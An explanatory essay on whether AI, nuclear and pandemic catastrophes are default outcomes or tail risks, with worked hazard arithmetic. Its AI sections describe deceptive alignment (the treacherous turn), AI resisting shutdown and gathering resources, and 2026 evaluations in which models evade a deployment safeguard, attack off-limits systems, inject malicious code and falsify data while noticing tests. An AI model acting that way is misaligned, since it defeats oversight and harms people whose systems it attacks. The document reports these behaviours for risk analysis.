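# Judging whether a catastrophe is the default course of events or a tail risk: AI, pandemics and nuclear war compared

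## What it means to call a catastrophe the default or a tail

Researchers who study threats to civilisation tend to describe a disaster either as where events are heading unless something changes, or as a remote possibility that deserves attention mainly because so much would be lost. AI, pandemics and nuclear war have each been described in both ways. The *default trajectory* is what happens if the present course continues, with no response beyond what people already expect. A *tail scenario* is an unlikely and usually severe outcome at the far end of the range of possibilities.

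Informed people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is the default or a tail risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Others are undecided, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

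This disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what the words mean. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about one in ten of those he wrote to. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least roughly a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

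### Three meanings of "default"

In the plainest sense, someone who calls a catastrophe the "default" thinks it is more likely than not, even after taking everything into account, including whatever people will do to prevent it.

Often, though, the speaker means *expected if nobody intervenes*. A kettle on a lit stove will boil dry if nobody turns off the gas, but somebody usually does. This is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event or policy occurs, and it can differ greatly from the overall probability. Suppose a disaster is 90% likely if the response to it is inadequate and 2% likely if the response is adequate, and there is a one in ten chance of an inadequate response. The overall probability is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 11%. Two analysts who agree on all these numbers will seem to disagree if one quotes the 90% and the other quotes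 the 11%. If they expected institutions to respond worse, and put the chance of an inadequate response at six in ten, the overall probability would rise to about 55%. The disaster would then be the default in the "more likely than not" sense too, even though the hazard itself was the same.

It is also hard to say what "nobody intervenes" covers. A company that tests its product because faulty products do not sell is reducing risk, but few people would call that an intervention. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) review 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. They assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep mitigating a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this assumption usually overstates future risk, since it leaves out new technology and better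 governance. They allow that it can also understate the risk, because economic development may make global systems more fragile.

In a third use, the default is *the view that stands until refuted*, much as a court presumes innocence. Beard and colleagues take as their epigraph a remark by the astronomer Carl Sagan that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake. Under that rule, safety is presumed and the pessimist has to prove the danger. Drug regulators apply the opposite rule and keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, traces part of the dispute to this difference over evidence, and to disagreement over whether precaution is premature or overdue. Some sceptical speakers go further and hold that a valid probability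 requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so any figure for AI doom is illegitimate, presumably including a low one.

A presumption determines who must provide evidence, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. People easily but mistakenly infer that a catastrophe is unlikely because nobody has shown that it will happen, or that it is probable because nobody has shown that we are safe from it.

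Calling a catastrophe a tail risk doesn't mean it is negligible, either. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Someone who accepts that arithmetic can consider a disaster clearly a tail risk and still give it a large share of their attention.

### Outcome, period, policy and threshold

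Whichever meaning a speaker intends, nobody can check the claim or compare it with others until the speaker specifies the outcome, the period, the assumed policy and the severity threshold.

With AI, the usual difficulty is defining the *outcome*. "P(doom)", the customary shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, has no settled definition. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it generally covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes treating existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, because humanity could keep one of biological survival, the capacity to run a civilisation and meaningful agency while losing another. People might all survive but permanently lose control of their future. A forecaster who counts that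 as doom will report a higher figure than one who counts only extinction, even if both assign the same probabilities to the same futures. The paper warns against directly combining estimates that differ in endpoint, time horizon or assumed conditions.

The *severity threshold* is separate from the kind of event. "Nuclear war" covers both a war that destroys one city and a war that ends agriculture in a hemisphere, and the first is easier to bring about than the second. Beard and colleagues found that some published estimates concern extinction, some concern a global catastrophe or a collapse, and some specify no severity at all. Comparing an estimate that specifies no severity with an extinction estimate makes one hazard look more likely than another when the only difference may be the threshold.

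The *period* a probability covers can also get changed, sometimes within a single article. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the same figure as the chance "by 2030". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten-year period. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, while 10% over roughly four years would be about 2.6% a year, or two and a half times as high.

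The best-known confusion over the *assumed policy* comes from climate science. Many readers took RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions, for "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. Van Vuuren et al. (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, judged that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", and the new set of scenarios for climate models leaves them out. Warming in 2100 reaches 3.3°C in the new high scenario, compared with 4.7°C in SSP5-8.5 and 2.9°C in a scenario that freezes current policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, attributes about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between the old extreme and current policies to real progress, and the rest to an old baseline that was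 never particularly likely.

### From a yearly hazard to a century

The period matters so much because small risks accumulate. Call the *annual hazard* h: the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h)², and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. The *cumulative risk*, the probability that the event happens at least once in t years, is what remains:

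cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h)^t

A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year is a tail risk in any one year but the expected outcome over a century. The chance of avoiding it for a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it happens at least once is about 63%. The cumulative risk passes 50% after 69 years.

| Annual hazard | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
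| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

Two people can agree on the hazard and still disagree about whether to call the event the default, because one is thinking about next year and the other about her grandchildren's lifetime.

The formula assumes that the hazard stays constant. If the hazard instead starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth of its value every year, the cumulative risk never rises above about 18%. The formula also assumes that the hazard is known. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Her average is 1%, but her risk for the century is half of 86.7%, or about 43%, well below the 63% she would get by putting her average into the formula. Uncertainty about a constant rate lowers the long-run figure, in this case because she thinks the rate may be zero, which would mean the catastrophe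 never happens.

### Where a rate comes from

People find the rate of a common event by counting how often it occurred in similar past cases. Those cases are the *reference class*, and the frequency of the outcome among them is the *base rate*. Forecasting from this record is called the *outside view*, while forecasting from how the particular case works is called the *inside view*. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argue that decision makers too readily see their problems as unique, and that predictions anchored on plans and scenarios are too optimistic.

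The standard illustration comes from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook for a school course on judgement and decision making. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he asked everyone after a year's work to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. The team had taken the inside view, extrapolating from its outline and its pace on the first chapters. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this all along, yet his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years to finish, and nobody ever used it.

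Kahneman calls the match between forecast and result a fluke and does not offer it as proof. He favours the outside view because a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and gives the forecaster an anchor to adjust from. Someone guessing the height of a woman, knowing only that she lives in New York, should start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. The inside view is still useful for making such adjustments. The method depends on a reference class that is properly chosen and contains cases to count.

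### When the record contains no events

Many of the worst kinds of catastrophe have never happened, so their base rate is zero. A base rate of zero is not much use as a forecast, because a dam that has gone a hundred years without failing can still fail. Statisticians have two ways to get a usable estimate from such a record.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the annual hazard after n years with no event. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the limit is about 3/n. For the dam's century without a failure, that is about 3%, which comes from solving (1 − h)^100 = 0.05 for the hazard h. A dam with that hazard would survive the century only one time in twenty. The limit is not an estimate of the hazard, because the dam's history is also compatible with much lower hazards, such as one in a million.

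The alternative is Bayesian. Beard and colleagues distinguish frequentist probability, which is based on how often events have occurred, from Bayesian probability, which measures a degree of belief. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, here a spread of belief over the hazards the dam might have, and revises it using the record. Laplace's prior treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n years without an event, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the coming year, which for the dam is 1/102, or just under 1%. Jeffreys's prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives ½/(n + 1), or about 0.5%.

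The difference between a 1% and a 0.5% annual chance of failure becomes large over a century. If we carry the uncertainty about the hazard through the dam's next hundred years, Laplace's prior implies a probability of failure of almost exactly one half, and Jeffreys's implies about 29%. The dam's record is the same in both cases, so the gap comes from an assumption made before anyone looked at the dam. In most scientific work the choice of prior would hardly matter, because accumulating data soon outweigh it, but Beard and colleagues note that the prior becomes disproportionately important where evidence is sparse. Both methods also assume that every year carried the same odds, which is doubtful for an ageing dam.

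### Building a probability from parts

When there is so little historical evidence, forecasters take the inside view and estimate the probability of a disaster from the steps that would lead to it. A *conjunctive* model requires several conditions to hold together. For example, a family dies in a house fire only if a fire starts, the smoke alarm fails and the way out is blocked. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough. For example, a car will not start if the battery is flat, the tank is empty or the starter motor has failed. If each of these conditions has an independent probability of 10%, the probability that the family dies is 0.1%, and the probability that the car fails to start is about 27%.

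It is rarely safe to assume that a disaster's conditions or causes are independent, but some limits on its probability hold without that assumption. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a conjunctive disaster is at most as probable as its least probable condition, and a disjunctive one is at least as probable as its most probable cause. Real disasters mix the two forms, and analysts have applied both to AI. Kahneman's textbook project is a small disjunctive case. Divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies each seemed too improbable to plan for, but the chance that some such event would delay the work was high.

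People can use the same form of model and still reach very different results. Beard and colleagues describe two assessments of the risk that laboratory work on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both assumed the same simple chain of events, in which someone is infected in the laboratory and biosecurity then fails. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

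## The view that AI catastrophe is where the present course leads

The people most pessimistic about AI think humanity will survive only if several things go right. They expect developers to build systems far more capable than people, and those systems to end human control unless somebody first solves several open problems. Many of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, but the best-known version of the argument comes from an Oxford philosopher.

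### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom titled the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) "Is the default outcome doom?". He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. His argument combines claims about goals, means and power.

The claim about goals is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) had already defended. It holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at physics and have calculating digits of pi as its only final goal. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be kind. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which goals a real system would probably have.

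The claim about means, known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare this to drivers bound for different places who all stop for fuel. Even without malice or a survival instinct, the pi machine has reasons to avoid shutdown, acquire more computers and resist changes to its goals. It calculates nothing once somebody switches it off, and more computers would give it more digits. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophical examination of the thesis, illustrates the reason to resist changes with an imagined agent called Sia, who is less likely to achieve her present ends if someone alters her desires.

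Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead over everyone else. People depend on land, energy and other resources, and their bodies are made of usable material. A system with the power to take these things and no particular concern for people would have a reason to take them.

Bostrom's conclusion is milder than his chapter title suggests. According to the formal reconstruction *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, he concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. "Plausible" is weaker than "more likely than not", and the premises could hardly support a stronger claim. To show that catastrophe is highly probable, one also has to show that developers will probably produce a system with dangerous goals.

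An obvious objection is that developers would test a system before releasing it, as carmakers do with self-driving cars. Bostrom answers that a system with bad goals and a good grasp of its situation would behave well during the tests, because good behaviour would get it released. He calls its later change in behaviour a *treacherous turn*. But if a deceptive system would pass every test, no test result can reassure us, and we might as well suspect the systems already in use. It is easier to defend the more moderate claim that a good result is less reassuring the better a system is at recognising tests.

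### What would have to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares, now MIRI's president, put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90%, much higher than Bostrom's wording implies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. Soares wrote the post partly because people kept wrongly assuming that he saw a small chance of an enormous harm. He thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that only a narrow range of them allow survival.

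He lists what would have to go right, under three headings:

- The world must be in a state that allows a rescue. There has to be some way of using an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer needs time, which probably means a lead of several years or rivals who hold back. Governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, which is to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. They have to notice every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
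- The developer must conduct itself well. Its staff have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, recognise signs of danger, and avoid splitting up or leaking the technology.

Soares calls this a toy model. He leaves out deliberate misuse, and he grants that success on one item could make up for failure on another. He also grants that the items are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. But he thinks the correlation mostly makes failure on all of them more likely, because the same incompetence would spoil each one. His example is the American response to COVID-19, in which he says the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He says his whole argument could fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything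 else.

The 90% is therefore largely a forecast about institutions. Someone who shared his view of the technology but had more faith in governments and companies would give a much lower number.

One commenter on Soares's post, titotal, pointed out that its list depends on an unstated premise, that an early rogue system would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected our ancestors for scientific ability. He cited the board game Go, where only a year separated the first AI victory over a professional from the last professional victory over the best AI. He called this a strong hint. But taking over the world would involve a lot of work that depends on data from the physical world, and Bensinger admitted that the Go example proves nothing about such work.

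In 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version with explicit premises, Bensinger supplied one. It concerns systems that can reason about all the hard sciences as well as people can. Condensed, it runs:

1. Such systems, if they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. They will not value human survival for its own sake.
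3. Developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then, given the points above, these systems will very likely kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

Bensinger says each of the first three premises holds "as a strong default", meaning without a breakthrough, so this is "default" in the sense of *expected if nobody intervenes*. Only the fifth premise turns the argument into a forecast that catastrophe is more likely than not. A reader could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion because they expect researchers to solve the problem or governments to stop the work in time.

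### The thesis of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding (quoted in a Lawfare review).

The book tries to explain why training would produce dangerous goals, which Bostrom left unexplained. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Developers do not design the mechanisms inside a modern AI model. They use an automated process to adjust billions of numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good, and they cannot tell from the numbers what the model's goals are. This process selects for behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In prehistory, people who sought out energy-rich food survived better,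 but they evolved a taste for sweetness rather than for energy itself, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. The book's online supplement gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may have come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, all of which lead to a red barn but could lead to very different outcomes once the system has more power.

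Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player, though nobody can predict its moves. They likewise predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict with people, without claiming to foresee how. The comparison supports the claim that people would lose such a conflict, but not that one would occur, which depends on what training puts into the system.

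In 2026 Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book against a review by the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, and stressed that its thesis is conditional. The title describes what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with modern methods. Whether anyone will do so soon is a separate question, which the authors don't consider easy. MIRI's greatest hope is a worldwide ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. Harms therefore objects when people treat the chance of a ban as a reason to think the danger is small, since a ban would happen because people had recognised the danger.

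Catastrophe could be nearly certain if the present course continues, yet less likely than not overall. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would put the chance of catastrophe at about 99% if somebody built a strong superintelligence without an alignment breakthrough, though Yudkowsky does not endorse any figure. Even if the 99% is right, a 60% chance of a halt or a breakthrough that removed the danger would lower the overall probability to about 40%. Soares made a stronger claim in 2022, because he gave his figure as an unconditional probability.

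### A slower route in which no system rebels

All these arguments involve a system that acts against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could become permanently powerless even without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI ability.

They begin by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, workers receive around 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so producers have to make things people want. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Even the cruellest regimes in history needed human labour, and they tended to collapse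 when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply would remove this dependence. A company that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to competitors that used AI. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and consumers' influence over production would shrink with them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing any say over the economy's direction. In the worse version, they could no longer afford land and energy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

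Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on people to notice and stop this, because each safeguard depends on the others. Voters might use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from automation could spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not solve the problem, because the owners would face the same competition. The paper calls the risk "substantial" but gives no probability, so it describes a default only in the conditional sense.

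The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that incentives would go unopposed for so long. He points out that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse. Societies usually interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, and he finds it implausible that this one would become powerless without serious conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects the struggle over AI to cause great disruption too, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. The forecast depends mostly on whether people resist while they can still withhold their labour and their votes still count.

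### Whether ordinary training is enough

The main objection to the rebellion scenarios is that ordinary training may produce acceptable goals without any breakthrough. Bentham's Bulldog, as quoted by Harms, gives this a probability of about 70%, and after allowing for several other ways out he puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misalignment at 2.6%. (He regards even that as an appalling number.)

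He relies mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. He says the resulting models are mostly friendly. He also rejects the comparison with evolution, because developers can anticipate new situations, train for them and penalise any move towards seizing power, whereas evolution could not plan ahead for contraception or artificial sweeteners. If ordinary training did produce models that would try to take over, he would expect current models to seriously consider a takeover in their written reasoning.

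Harms concedes that human foresight is an advantage over evolution, but he sees little sign that AI companies are using it with enough care. He also points out that Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney, xAI's Grok and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users all behaved badly after training. In his view, current models seem friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much damage when they go wrong. He adds that training on approval rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. If slaveholders had supplied the ratings, the model would have learned to argue for slavery. He would not expect training to reward takeover plans, since they could not succeed during training. He thinks the first real ones would sound benevolent, such as a wish to reach more people in order to help them.

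Part of this reply may address a claim the blogger did not make. Harms later added a note accepting that the blogger probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general, which include techniques that do not depend on raters' approval. The flattery problem does much less damage to that broader claim. The disagreement remains over whether good conduct learned in familiar situations will generalise to a system with far more power and options that no trainer foresaw.

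### What the 2026 evaluations add

Developers now test for something close to this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests released with it in September 2026, describes one such test. The model faced extremely hard hacking exercises, and the testers had planted an easier way to get the answer by attacking a service that was off limits. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not built training exercises to target this test, so the result is some evidence that restraint can carry over to unfamiliar situations, as the optimists predict.

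OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 real internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Serious misconduct flags fell from 73 to 34. In one of the remaining cases, Astra rewrote a deployment script to get around a safeguard. The improvement is large, but at that rate a million tasks would still produce about 630 such flags. That may be tolerable in a coding assistant, because people can usually undo its mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems whose mistakes would be irreversible.

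The UK's AI Security Institute got a more worrying result from the same model. It simulated difficult hacking challenices in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted outside systems, in some cases inventing identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. Its restraint in OpenAI's test therefore did not carry over reliably to this fairly similar one. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra targeted outside systems in only 2 of 500 runs. The experiment does not show that Astra has a lasting hostile goal, or what it would do on a real network. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its behaviour.

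The same uncertainty applies to favorable test results. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

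The treacherous turn is a matter of degree, because the more often dangerous systems recognise a test, the less a pass should raise our confidence that a system's goals are acceptable. Suppose we think a system's goals are equally likely to be acceptable or dangerous, and that a system with acceptable goals always passes. If half of the dangerous systems would fail, a pass raises the probability of acceptable goals from 50% to 67%. If dangerous systems recognise the test and only one in twenty fails, a pass raises it to just 51%.

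Astra's improvement does not seem to come from test awareness alone. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which Astra or its predecessor had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check misses any awareness a model doesn't write down, and OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

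A developer can consider its current models fairly safe without rejecting the pessimists' thesis about later ones. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that a model would exploit its access inside a powerful organisation as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field was still working in "easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and that nobody has yet seen how today's models would fare on that problem.

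## The view that a small yearly risk of nuclear war becomes near-certain in time

Few people who worry about nuclear war expect it this year. They argue that even a small chance of war each year makes war almost certain eventually if the risk continues indefinitely. Two former US defence secretaries took opposite sides. James Schlesinger said in 2009 that the country would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, who held the post during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, concluded that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations".

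Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, compares the two in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) and agrees with McNamara. In *Rethinking National Security*, he points out that a yearly risk of one in 500 grows over an 80-year life to nearly one in six, the risk in a round of Russian roulette.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war never shrinks, war eventually becomes near-certain, but how long that takes depends on the size of the risk. If near-certain means a 95% chance, it takes about 150 years at 2% a year, 300 years at 1% and 3,000 years at 0.1%. Schlesinger and McNamara could therefore both be right about the next decade, and most of the dispute is over how large the risk is and whether it will last.

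### Hellman's model

In 2008 Hellman published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. To keep the task manageable he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, takes his students through the four steps:

1. Something happens that could set off a crisis. Hellman counts three such events between 1960 and 2010: the United States put missiles in Turkey, President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe angered Russia. Three events in 50 years is 6% a year.
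2. The event leads to a major crisis. Only the missiles in Turkey did, so the probability is one in three, and a Cuban crisis has a 2% chance of occurring each year.
3. Somebody uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. Hellman puts this at 10% to 50%.
4. The first use leads to full-scale war. He again uses 10% to 50%.

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened, so he can multiply them:

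low end: 6% × ⅓ × 10% × 10% = 0.02% a year

high end: 6% × ⅓ × 50% × 50% = 0.5% a year

Hellman's first two steps together rest on a single observation, one Cuban crisis in fifty years. If he had counted ten initiating events, the rate would have been 20% a year and the chance of each becoming a crisis one in ten, which still gives 2% a year.

For the third step, Hellman relies on estimates by people involved in the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman sets aside Bundy's and Dillon's views because they lacked important facts. They did not know that the Soviet submarines hunted by American destroyers carried nuclear torpedoes. Soviet troops in Cuba also had battlefield nuclear weapons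 to repel an invasion, a possibility to which Kennedy's advisers had given little thought. This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it does not show by how much. Using his 1% for the third step would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every war that starts outside Cuba. The bound holds only if his inputs for Cuba are not too high, and they may be. The worst crisis of the nuclear age happened in Cuba, so a rate based on that one crisis probably overstates how often another will happen there.

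Even at 0.5% a year, the top of Hellman's range, the chance of full-scale war within a century is 39%. The cumulative risk passes 50% after about 140 years at that rate, and after about 3,500 years at 0.02% a year.

He later switched to a cruder method with fewer inputs to get wrong. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter from 2021, he estimates the yearly risk only to the nearest power of ten. A risk of 10% a year is almost certainly too high, because the chance of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war would then be less than one in 500. He considers 0.1% too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war. At a rate of one crisis on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in war. That leaves 1% a year, by which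 he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

The argument that 0.1% a year is too low is the weaker half of the case. If each crisis carried Kennedy's odds of war, fifteen crises would almost certainly produce one, but at Bundy's odds the chance is only 14%. One major crisis in 66 years is a rate of 1.5% a year, so even if half of such crises ended in war, they would add less than 0.8% a year to the risk. Lesser crises and accidents would have to supply the rest of a 1% yearly risk. Hellman lists six lesser crises since 2001, including the wars in Georgia and Ukraine, but does not say how likely any of them was to escalate.

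### Other routes to a yearly figure

Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities in 2019, combined the historical record with expert surveys and the predictions of superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. She estimated the yearly risk at 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia.

The second figure matches the simple average of three estimates she cites: 0.9% from a model of accidental war, 0.24% from a 2015 poll of security experts and about 0.01% from the superforecasters. The accident model accounts for more than three quarters of their sum, but its 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. Without it, the average would be about 0.13%.

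The 1.1% figure combines estimates for different kinds of event. One input, 1.4%, is based on a single wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years, which happened when only one country had them. Another, about 2.2%, comes from a 2005 survey that asked about the chance of any kind of nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred in that time. Rodriguez calls her totals "deceptively precise".

The physicist David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2004, gave a higher figure of 2% a year in an interview with Ghose, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'* (2026). He started from estimates of 1% a year made after the Cold War and raised them because arms treaties have disappeared, there are wars in Europe and Iran, and people talk openly about using nuclear weapons. He said this was "not a rigorous estimate".

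Gross puts the risk at 2% a year and says this gives humanity an expected lifetime of about 35 years. That figure is the half-life, the time it takes for the chance of war to reach one half. The average wait at 2% a year is 50 years. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next 50 years would be about 36%, which is alarming but not "very small".

He also treats nuclear war as the end of humanity. So does the headline of Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026), which reports an appeal by Gross and two other laureates and gives civilisation a half-life of 34 years. But experts' answers in a 2008 survey that Rodriguez cites imply a yearly risk of about 0.39% for nuclear war that kills at least a million people, 0.12% for at least a billion and 0.011% for human extinction. On those figures, fewer than one in thirty of the wars that kill at least a million people would kill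 everyone.

American officials and their advisers have been estimating the risk since the early 1950s. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), compiled by "ajj", collects the public figures. A 1953 paper on war damage insurance from the RAND think tank assumed a risk of 10% a year. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a median estimate of 0.5% and a mean of 1%, and the Office of Civil Defense gave a median of 1% and a mean of 2%. By 1983 the Federal Emergency Management Agency was using 0.1% or less.

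For the years since the Cold War, ajj found figures of around 1% from James Stavridis, a retired admiral, and William Perry, a former defence secretary. Stavridis raised his to 10% during the confrontation with North Korea in 2017. The insurance market Lloyd's put the chance of a war that destroys the main cities of the United States, Russia and China at 0.11% a year. The Coast Guard's figure of 0.24% is indirect, because ajj worked it out from the ratio between two of the service's risk scores. Nobody could check any of these numbers, and the long official record is mostly evidence that informed people's estimates usually fell between 0.1% and 2%.

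### The 2024 survey

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists so far, run for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The respondents were 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

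The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. Over the twenty-odd years in question, the experts' estimate works out to about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.05%. At the experts' rate, the cumulative risk would pass 50% after about 280 years and reach 95% after about 1,200. At the superforecasters' rate, it would take about 1,400 years to pass 50% and 6,000 to reach 95%.

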